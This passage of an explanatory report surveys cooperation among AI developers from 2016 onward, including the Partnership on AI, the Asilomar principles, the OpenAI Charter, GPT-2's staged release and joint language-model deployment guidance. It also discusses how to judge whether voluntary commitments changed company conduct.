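# Cooperation Initiatives Among AI Developers, 2016 to 2026

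## How AI developers cooperate and how to judge the results

Companies that compete to build artificial intelligence (AI) also work together on some of its risks. Since 2016 they have founded joint bodies, signed shared principles, written guidance for their industry, made promises to governments, warned one another of threats and tested each other's models. A "cooperation initiative" is any body, statement, pledge, agreement or exercise in which two or more competing AI developers take part. Most of these initiatives rely on voluntary commitments, meaning public promises about conduct that no law required at the time. It is usually harder to judge whether these promises changed anything than whether the companies kept them.

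The same few companies take part in many of the initiatives. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google does most of its AI research through its laboratory Google DeepMind. All three build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also develop models. Some of these companies have invested in their rivals: Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. IBM, the chip designer Nvidia, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI also join many initiatives, but Chinese developers seldom do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024,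 and only one of them, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why competitors might cooperate on safety. Careful testing takes money and time, and a company that does it may lose the advantage of reaching the market first. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, so they will not reliably pay more for a safer one, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Each company may therefore want everyone to test carefully and still cut its own testing for fear that the others will cut theirs. This is a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own reach a result that none of them wanted. The paper names five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate,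 lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and all lose heavily if everyone cheats. The argument assumes that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, and the authors concede that this may not be true of AI.

Companies have other reasons to join, including a better reputation and some influence over any rules that follow. Wang and her co-authors say voluntary measures have advantages, such as room to try different methods, but warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

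### Kinds of initiative

Initiatives differ most in what they require of companies that join. A statement of principles requires the least, because a company only declares that it holds certain values and takes on no task or deadline. A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports ten principles, including the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense. According to the launch account in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. An outsider would struggle to show whether or when a company had broken such a principle.

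Members of a standing body give it money and staff time and attend its meetings over years. The best-known example among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Joint guidance is voluntary advice that several organisations write together on how developers should do a task, such as releasing a language model.

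When companies make a pledge to a government, they promise specific conduct to someone with power over them. The commitments the White House obtained in 2023 included red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses) and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who has them run and alter it. Officials can remind a company of its promise and threaten legislation if it does nothing. Some similar pledges are made to the public. In Munich in 2024, for example, technology companies promised to act against deceptive AI content in elections.

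Information sharing exposes a company more, because members of an agreement tell their rivals in confidence about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities they have found, and a rival could in principle use what it learns. In joint testing, a developer lets a competitor probe its models for faults.

A self-regulatory organisation would bind its members more tightly than other forms of cooperation. It is run or funded by an industry, sets rules for its members and checks that they follow them, as FINRA does for brokers in the United States. AI developers have planned one. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies reportedly have in mind the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI,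 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

These kinds overlap in practice. The companies that made the 2023 commitments promised, among other things, to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. The Frontier Model Forum has since published technical reports, partly to help companies carry out their pledges. The table classifies each initiative by its main demand.

| Date | Initiative | Kind | Content |
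|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Standing body | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft found a non-profit organisation on good practice in AI |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Statement of principles | Researchers, including staff of rival developers, endorse 23 principles after a conference in California |
| May 2021 | Partnership on AI recommendations on publication | Joint guidance | Advice on publishing AI research that could cause harm |
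| June 2022 | Best practices for deploying language models | Joint guidance | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish shared recommendations |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Pledge | Seven companies make eight commitments; eight more join in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Standing body | Four developers found an industry association; Amazon and Meta join in May 2024 |
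| October 2023 | Partnership on AI guidance on foundation models | Joint guidance | Advice on releasing general-purpose models safely |
| November 2023 | Safety-testing statement at Bletchley Park | Pledge | Developers at a UK summit back government testing of their models |
| December 2023 | AI Alliance | Standing body | IBM, Meta and other organisations form a group for open AI development |
| February 2024 | Munich election accord | Pledge | Technology companies promise measures against deceptive AI content in elections |
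| April 2024 | Child-safety principles with the charity Thorn | Pledge | Developers promise to guard against AI-made child sexual abuse material |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Pledge | Sixteen companies promise, among other things, to publish safety frameworks |
| September 2024 | White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse | Pledge | Model developers and data providers promise steps against abusive imagery |
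| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum information-sharing agreement | Information sharing | Member companies agree to exchange findings on threats and flaws |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests | Joint testing | Each company publishes results of its tests on the other's models |
| September 2026 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported name) | Self-regulatory organisation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan a standards body |
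| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Pledge | Governments and developers sign a joint declaration |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Statement of principles | AI companies and others set out ten principles |

The French presidency published the Paris Call on 9 November in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere were among the developers that joined, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026).

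### Compliance, added effect, lapse and codification

Compliance means doing what a commitment says, whatever the reason. Added effect is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the initiative. A lapse is the end or weakening of a commitment through withdrawal, rewording, a missed deadline or inactivity. Codification means turning a voluntary commitment into a legal duty.

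An invented case shows how compliance with a promise can differ from the promise's added effect. Company A has had a policy for testing new models on its website since 2022. In 2024 it signs a promise to publish such a policy. It complies fully from the first day, but the promise has no added effect because the policy already existed. Company B has no policy when it signs. It then publishes one that leaves out half of what it promised. B complies only in part, but if it would otherwise have published nothing, everything in its policy is added effect. Two years later, A deletes a section that the promise required, which is a lapse. A new statute then orders every large developer to publish a testing policy, which is codification. From then on, the two policies are weak evidence of the promise's effect, since both companies would need one anyway.

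A promise that changed nothing when Company A signed it may still have an added effect later, if it stops the company from dropping a policy that has become inconvenient. A study of only the first year would miss this effect.

A voluntary commitment that is replaced by law should be counted as codified rather than lapsed. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, so a commitment replaced by such a law has ended as planned. Some of this replacement has already happened at state level. According to Tam's *United States*, a guide to American rules for frontier developers, a California act in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.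 New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

Federal policy is less clear. Tam counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary safeguards. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A government deadline puts pressure on a company, but the commitment remains voluntary unless the law requires it. In early December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI and had passed none of them.

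### What the evidence can establish

Compliance is the easiest of the four to check if the commitment is precise. If a company promises to publish a policy by a certain date, anyone can check its website that day. Vaguer promises need interpretation first. Wang and her co-authors, who scored the 16 signatories of the White House commitments, had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, about three quarters, and then the whole team settled the rest. Independent scoring is better evidence than a company's report on itself, though the scores still depend partly on how the scorers interpret vague wording.

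A lapse often leaves evidence, such as an older version of a web page or a deadline that passed without any announcement. Inactivity is harder to detect because organisations rarely announce that a working group has stopped meeting. For codification, comparing the law with the promise is enough to show that the law now covers what was promised, but not that the promise led to the law, which legislators might have passed anyway.

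Added effect is the hardest to establish because it depends on what a company would have done if it had not signed. A natural first step is to compare its conduct before and after signing. If the company was already doing what it promised, there is little change to explain. If it changed course soon afterwards, the promise may have caused the change, but so may a new product, a scandal or an approaching law.

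Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign can help to separate these causes. Suppose ten companies promise to publish their test results and ten similar companies do not. The number that publish rises from four to nine among the signatories and from two to five among the others. Since the others gained three without a promise, the estimated effect of the promise is five minus three, or two companies. This estimate is only valid if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the promise. It will be too low if the others were copying the signatories.

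This comparison is hard to make for frontier AI because so many of the leading developers sign the same pledges that few comparable companies remain outside. Wang and her co-authors scored only signatories, and only once. The automated part of their search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, so a company could get credit for something it did before making its promise. Their scores are evidence about compliance, but they provide little evidence about whether the pledges changed what companies did. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment soon after making it, so that the public can learn whether anything changed.

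Internal documents could settle more cases than any score. A budget request that cites a pledge is close to direct proof that the pledge influenced the company. So is a memo showing that staff planned to drop a test until someone pointed out that the company had promised to run it. These documents mostly become public through lawsuits, official inquiries and departing employees, so the available sample is small and unrepresentative. A memo can also give a convenient reason for a decision instead of the real one.

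Public disclosures have a different weakness, which is that they may not match what companies actually do. Wang and her co-authors used only what companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports, although just one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero may reflect poor security, or good security that the company keeps quiet about to avoid helping thieves. Scores can also be too high. A published policy can earn a mark even if staff ignore it, and some companies met the indicators on labelling AI-made sound and images "vacuously", in the paper's words, because they made no models of that type. The problem is worst for information sharing, where secrecy is part of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning reached every rival in time or was never sent.

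Signatories may also differ from other companies before they sign. A developer with a large safety team gives up little by promising safety tests, so it has good reason to sign early. The White House scores fit this pattern. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, and Wang and her co-authors suspect that the first group's business practices matched the commitments better. Companies also often help draft the text, so they can shape it to suit themselves. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, all took part in developing the Dumfries House Principles. High compliance among signatories may therefore reflect who signed and who wrote the text more than any effect of signing.

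Reporting on the events of late 2026 is also second-hand. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* attributes the hope of launching the new standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 to unnamed people. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives a fuller list of the body's planned duties but relies on the same reporting, so the two articles amount to one source. OpenAI's statement of 15 September confirms that the three companies are working on a body, but not its launch date or duties, which the companies could still change.

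## Shared principles and the Partnership on AI, 2016 to 2020

At first, AI developers made one another few promises that outsiders could check. Several of the largest companies set up the Partnership on AI as a forum for discussion, and many of their researchers signed a list of principles. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter with more specific promises about its rivals. A year later, its cautious release of the language model GPT-2 gave the field a chance to turn general principles into a common practice.

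### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, a non-profit organisation usually known as the Partnership on AI. In their press release, the founders promised to do research together, publish it under an open licence and recommend best practices. They said the organisation did not intend to lobby governments (press release reproduced in TelecomTV, *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, 2016). Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft (Conn, *Partnership on AI*, 2016).

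The founders promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. In January 2017 Apple joined as a sixth founding company, and the Partnership named six independent directors. According to TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*, they included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so the Partnership counted it as a civil society group, like the ACLU. The Partnership's money came from the founding companies, which had pledged several years of funding but did not disclose the amount, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

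Equal seats gave outside groups a say in what the Partnership published, but no power over what its members did. Companies could ignore its recommendations without breaking any rule. The Partnership's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* says members "endeavor to uphold" tenets such as protecting people's privacy and being accountable to a broad range of stakeholders.

Later in 2017 the Partnership on AI admitted 22 more organisations, eight of them companies and 14 non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and UNICEF. It also announced a fellowship for people at non-profits and working groups to draft best practices. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit or civic groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

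In these years the Partnership mostly produced research and educational material. It ran a symposium on bias in machine learning, studied how organisations explain the decisions of their AI systems and oversaw a competition to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos). It sometimes took positions on policy, opposing the use of algorithms to decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial and asking governments to create special visas for AI researchers. These positions concerned courts and immigration offices, so they placed little burden on the member companies. The Partnership published an explanatory guide to facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft both sold, but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

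#### Two departures in 2020

The Chinese search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 as its first Chinese member and left in June 2020. Baidu gave the membership fee and its own financial difficulties as the reason, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which also cites an estimate by the magazine Wired that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion, about 50,000 times a fee of $300,000, and Clark (2020), in *Import AI 202*, found the financial explanation puzzling for this reason. Experts pointed instead to the growing tension between the United States and China, although nobody outside Baidu has shown that this was the cause. Clark was more worried about the consequences, and asked where Chinese and American developers could talk if they could not do so at the Partnership.

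Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its main complaint, set out in its resignation letter, was that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it saw no prospect that the Partnership would support one. That disagreement would have been hard to settle in any forum that worked by consensus.

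Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making incremental changes because of their membership, citing Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake competition. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had changed how some companies handled these problems internally, but declined to name the participants. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most impact.

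It is difficult to say who was right. Joining a competition is a fairly small change, and outsiders could not check the internal changes because Lyons did not say which companies had made them. But Access Now had been a member for only a year and might not have seen them.

#### The Partnership today

The Partnership still exists and has more than 150 partners in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). In 2025 it received 53% of its revenue from companies and the rest from philanthropy. The partner list in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but not Anthropic or any large Chinese developer. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are also missing, and the report does not explain why.

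The Partnership's recent work covers the effects of AI on workers, the use of AI inside large companies and the monitoring of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It has also published a framework on synthetic media and, in 2023, guidance on deploying foundation models. In July 2026 it announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will record what they have done to make AI more trustworthy, along with a yearly independent report on the results. The site should open to the public in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said in *Partnership on AI Announces New Global Initiatives to Measure Progress* that the field has enough principles but lacks proof of what good practice looks like. The hub could partly answer Access Now's complaint, since it might show whether companies' conduct has changed. But the organisations will supply their own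 entries, so the reliability of those entries will depend largely on how closely the yearly report checks them.

### The Asilomar principles

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held in California in January 2017. Before the conference, the institute's staff collected reports on the benefits and dangers of AI, drew up a list of possible principles, and revised it after surveying the people invited. At the conference, small groups discussed the wording and proposed changes. The institute then asked the participants which principles they supported and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them endorsed. These cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues.

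This procedure produced wide agreement but favoured wording that hardly anyone could object to. A proposal failed if 12 out of 100 participants disliked it, even when the other 88 thought it the most important on the list. A principle that set a particular safety test or a limit on the speed of development would probably have met that much opposition.

More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed the principles since then. Signatories included DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. They signed as individuals, so their employers took on no obligations. California's legislature endorsed the principles in an August 2018 resolution, which also required nothing of developers.

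The fifth principle, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It addresses the collective action problem that Askell and her co-authors described two years later. The principle is hard to apply. Suppose two developers each cut the testing of a new model from three months to one because each wants to launch first. Whether they have cut corners depends on how much testing a model needs, and in 2017 developers had no agreed safety standard for advanced AI systems, so both could say that one month was enough. The principle also does not specify what cooperation would involve or what the other teams should do if one refuses to take part.

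### The OpenAI Charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Only one developer wrote the Charter, so it is not itself a cooperation initiative, but much of it concerns how OpenAI would behave towards others. OpenAI promised to cooperate actively with other research and policy institutions and to help create a global community to deal with the problems of AGI. It was publishing most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and to put more weight on sharing its work on safety, policy and standards.

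OpenAI promised in its Charter that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A leading developer that believed the promise would have less reason to rush its testing, since OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it. The promise is more specific than the race-avoidance principle, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were acceptable and whether success was near, and it might know little about the rival's progress because companies usually keep this secret. No other large developer publicly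 made the same offer in these years. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it told investors that its duties under the Charter came before their returns, which made the offer somewhat more credible. The promise was still untested at the end of 2020, because OpenAI had never said that another project had come close.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Within a year, OpenAI acted on the Charter's remark about publishing less. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI cited the Charter and withheld the largest version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or write spam in bulk. It published a much smaller version and released larger ones over the following nine months.

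| Date in 2019 | Size of the new version | What else OpenAI published or did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the models' output and a basic tool for detecting such text |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Release of the full model |

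The staged release was meant to let people study a weaker model, look for misuse and prepare defences before a stronger one became public. OpenAI gave four universities and research institutes access to larger versions for this purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported research by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, so the model's average output was probably less convincing. Automatic detectors reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s. A detector that is right about 95% of human-written texts wrongly flags 50 in every thousand, and OpenAI thought that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

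OpenAI still released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The lack of strong evidence might mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the delay had helped, or that misuse was hard to detect, and there is no way to tell which from the release alone.

#### How other groups responded

Many machine-learning researchers suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to get media attention and thought that doing so made its work harder to check, while people in AI policy were mostly positive about the decision, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lawfare reported that some critics suggested OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI".

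Several groups with similar models followed OpenAI's example, at least for a time. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2-style model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote and detected fake news. OpenAI said that these groups had explicitly adopted a similar staged approach. In August the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a medium-sized version of its text generator and noted that it was equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This is fairly good evidence that the other groups' limits influenced AI21 Labs, because it chose its own limit by reference to theirs.

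Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, came close to ending the experiment. He used free computing time from Google to train his own attempted copy of the full model and planned to publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he changed his mind and gave his reasons in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Within days Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published one, arguing that it was easy enough to build that holding it back gave little protection. In September the software company Salesforce asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review its plans for CTRL, a slightly larger model, before releasing it all at once rather than in stages.

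OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. These conversations were awkward because they involved unreleased commercial systems, and OpenAI often did not know whom to contact at another organisation or how such a discussion should work. A standing body such as the Partnership on AI could help with this. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes a dinner the Partnership hosted with OpenAI in March 2019 on whether researchers should review risky work before publishing it. The two organisations began a joint project on publication norms that June, and the Partnership issued its recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021).

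By the end of 2020 developers discussed publication risks far more than they had before GPT-2, but they had agreed on no common rules, such as a threshold at which a model became too risky to publish, a set of tests to run first, or a minimum delay between release stages. OpenAI also changed its own practice in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, as a paid online service and withheld the model weights. This let OpenAI cut off abusive users and charge for access. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that withholds its weights is following a safety norm or protecting a product.

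### Can principles without duties change conduct?

Supporters argue that voluntary principles can work even when nobody can enforce them. Employees, customers and journalists learn from a public principle what to expect from a company. If the company then acts differently, they notice, and they criticize it, resign or take their business elsewhere. A company that foresees this will often keep to the principle, sometimes even when breaking it would be profitable. The argument depends on several assumptions, and the cases from 2016 to 2020 support some of them better than others.

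People must first know what to expect, and the race-avoidance principle is too vague for that. A developer and its critics could disagree in good faith about whether it had cut corners. Principles can also conflict. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose founding tenets, as Leibowicz and her co-authors point out, include a commitment to open research. But OpenAI wrote in its own Charter that it expected to publish less. Whether it published or withheld GPT-2, it would have disappointed somebody who had read one of these documents. Staged release created clearer expectations than either document because other developers could see how OpenAI had done it and copy the size of its releases.

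Outsiders must also be able to see a breach. The GPT-2 case was unusually easy to follow because anyone could see which models a group had published. Outsiders mostly could not see how long or how well a company tested for safety internally. The Partnership did little to help, as it seldom revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. If its discussions did change how a company worked, neither Access Now nor anyone else outside the company could easily have found out.

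The argument also assumes that a breach hurts the company responsible. But critics of GPT-2's release penalized OpenAI for being cautious, because most researchers expected openness. Inside the Partnership, Access Now's strongest sanction was to leave, and the companies carried on without it. Pressure from the wider public seems to have been more effective. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during mass protests over policing and race. The Partnership had taken no position on the technology, so the companies cannot have been following its advice.

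Finally, a company has to lose more from breaching a principle than it would gain. The GPT-2 episode was only a mild test of this, because the market for text generators was still small in 2019. The Allen Institute is a non-profit, and Hugging Face did not depend on being first with a large model, so both lost little by holding back for a few months. Access Now's *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* had already said, when the group joined, that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards behind them. The experience of these years fits that view but does not prove it. Principles influenced some developers when they had little to lose, and no developer had yet had to choose between a shared principle and a product worth billions of dollars.

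## Joint guidance on releasing language models, 2021 to 2023

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection to a model on the developer's servers. A customer's program for writing product descriptions, for example, would send each request to OpenAI and get text back. OpenAI chose an API over a public release because it brought in income, allowed control over misuse, and gave access to smaller companies, most of which could not afford to run so large a model themselves.

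GPT-3 could summarise documents, answer questions, and write essays and computer code, so OpenAI could not foresee everything that customers would do with it. The company had to decide who could use the model, what they could build with it and how closely to monitor them. By 2022 Cohere and AI21 Labs were also offering language models through APIs and faced the same decisions. A spammer turned away by one company could try another, so each company's rules would work better if its competitors had similar ones.

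### The OpenAI and Stanford workshop

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI and several universities, including Stanford, met to discuss GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports the discussion without naming the speakers, because they met under the Chatham House Rule. Readers cannot tell which views came from OpenAI's staff.

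Participants noted that OpenAI could constrain GPT-3 more easily by offering it through an API than by publishing the model. They left open who should get access and how a large group of outsiders could red-team it. Some thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Most agreed that frontier developers should use this time to set norms for those who followed.

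They agreed less about the risks these norms should address. Some expected GPT-3 to make disinformation much cheaper, while others thought that paying people to write it might still cost less. Some also doubted that companies like OpenAI had the standing to decide for society which biases to remove from a model. The report proposed no rules and ended with research questions, such as which tests could show that a model was safe for a particular use. Alex Tamkin and Deep Ganguli, who co-wrote the report, repeated the call for norms in a 2021 article. Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022) links that article to the recommendations that three developers published a year later.

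### The joint recommendations of June 2022

By early 2022 OpenAI had dealt with misuse of GPT-3 for almost two years and had stopped hundreds of actors, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of outputs to hinder long misleading articles, but a pilot study suggested that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Such findings could help rivals facing the same abusers, and OpenAI said it was discussing many of these problems with other companies that offered language models.

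On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published *Best practices for deploying language models*, a short joint statement with three headings, on OpenAI's website.

Under "Prohibit misuse", the companies recommend that providers publish rules against material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support). The rules should name the fields that need extra scrutiny and ban unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Providers should also build systems to enforce the rules, which may include rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.

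"Mitigate unintentional harm" covers failures that occur without abuse. A provider should evaluate its model thoroughly, reduce bias in the training text and use techniques such as learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained further to produce the kind they prefer. The provider should also document for its customers the faults that remain, such as a tendency to write insecure code.

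Under the last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", providers should build diverse teams, seek broad input and publish what they learn about safety and misuse. They should also treat workers in the supply chain with respect, for instance by letting data labelers opt out of a task.

Almost every item leaves the provider to decide how much is enough. For example, if one company's filter blocked nine in ten abusive requests and another's blocked only one in ten, both could say that they enforce their rules with a content filter. The guidance describes its recommendations as preliminary and expected to change significantly as more is learned.

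Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support, but none promised to adopt the recommendations. Microsoft, for example, welcomed "this and other efforts". John Bansemer of CSET and Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also supported the guidance. Liang considered it a first step and asked for more detailed principles and more voices from universities and civil society. He added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. This was a reasonable concern, since the guidance suited the business of the three companies that wrote it, all of which sold API access.

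### Effect on OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's published policies make it possible to compare what the company did before and after it signed the joint text.

| Recommendation | OpenAI before June 2022 | OpenAI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publish rules against misuse | Barred spam, harassment and astroturfing from 2020 | Merged its rules on uses and content into one policy in February 2023 |
| Filter harmful content | Offered customers a free filter by November 2021 | Still offers a free moderation tool |
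| Train models to behave more safely | Offered InstructGPT models, which were less likely to produce harmful outputs | Trains models to refuse harmful instructions |
| Enforce the rules, for example by approving applications | Reviewed applications before launch | Stopped requiring approval in October 2022 and registration in November 2022 |

The recommendations mostly described what OpenAI was already doing. When OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, it already listed the filter, the reviews and monitoring for misuse among its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Cohere and AI21 Labs may have changed more if their earlier rules were weaker, but OpenAI's policies are not evidence of whether they did.

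Application approval is the exception, because OpenAI dropped it within five months of recommending it. Before that, any application that served more than five people needed OpenAI's approval, and a developer that launched without it could lose access to the API, according to Packt's developer guide *Going live*. OpenAI usually replied to requests within two working days, and sometimes refused them. From 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for an answer, according to an OpenAI notice quoted in the company forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*. Compulsory registration ended on 9 November, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025). In an explanation quoted in another forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said it would monitor for violations instead, and expected this to prevent misuse more effectively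 and cause developers less trouble.

OpenAI may have been right to drop approval, because a reviewer sees only what a developer plans to build, while monitoring covers what people do with the product. However, monitoring usually catches abuse only after it has started. OpenAI did not breach the joint recommendations, which listed approval as one possible measure, but signing them did not stop it from dropping a safeguard that slowed its customers down.

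### ChatGPT and downloadable models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after it ended registration. The joint recommendations drew on the companies' experience with APIs, through which a provider supplies a model to businesses that build applications for their own users. OpenAI built ChatGPT itself and offered it directly to the public. It could still ban misuse, filter content and monitor users, but it had no outside developer's plans to review.

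In 2020 OpenAI warned that applications that let people easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt were "especially susceptible to misuse". It suggested safeguards such as restricting the topic or keeping a person involved. ChatGPT was an application of this type, and the joint recommendations contained no advice on how a provider should review its own product.

Downloadable models created a bigger gap. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, which people could run on their own hardware. The joint text was written in the hope that it would be useful however a company released its models, and parts of it were. The developer of a downloadable model can still filter its training data, test the model and document its weaknesses. But it cannot limit how many requests people make, approve their applications or end their access. It can put its rules in a licence, but it often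 won't know who has broken them.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The Partnership on AI tried to write guidance for every type of release of foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt for many tasks. It published a version for public comment, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), on 24 October 2023, just over a week before the UK's summit at Bletchley Park.

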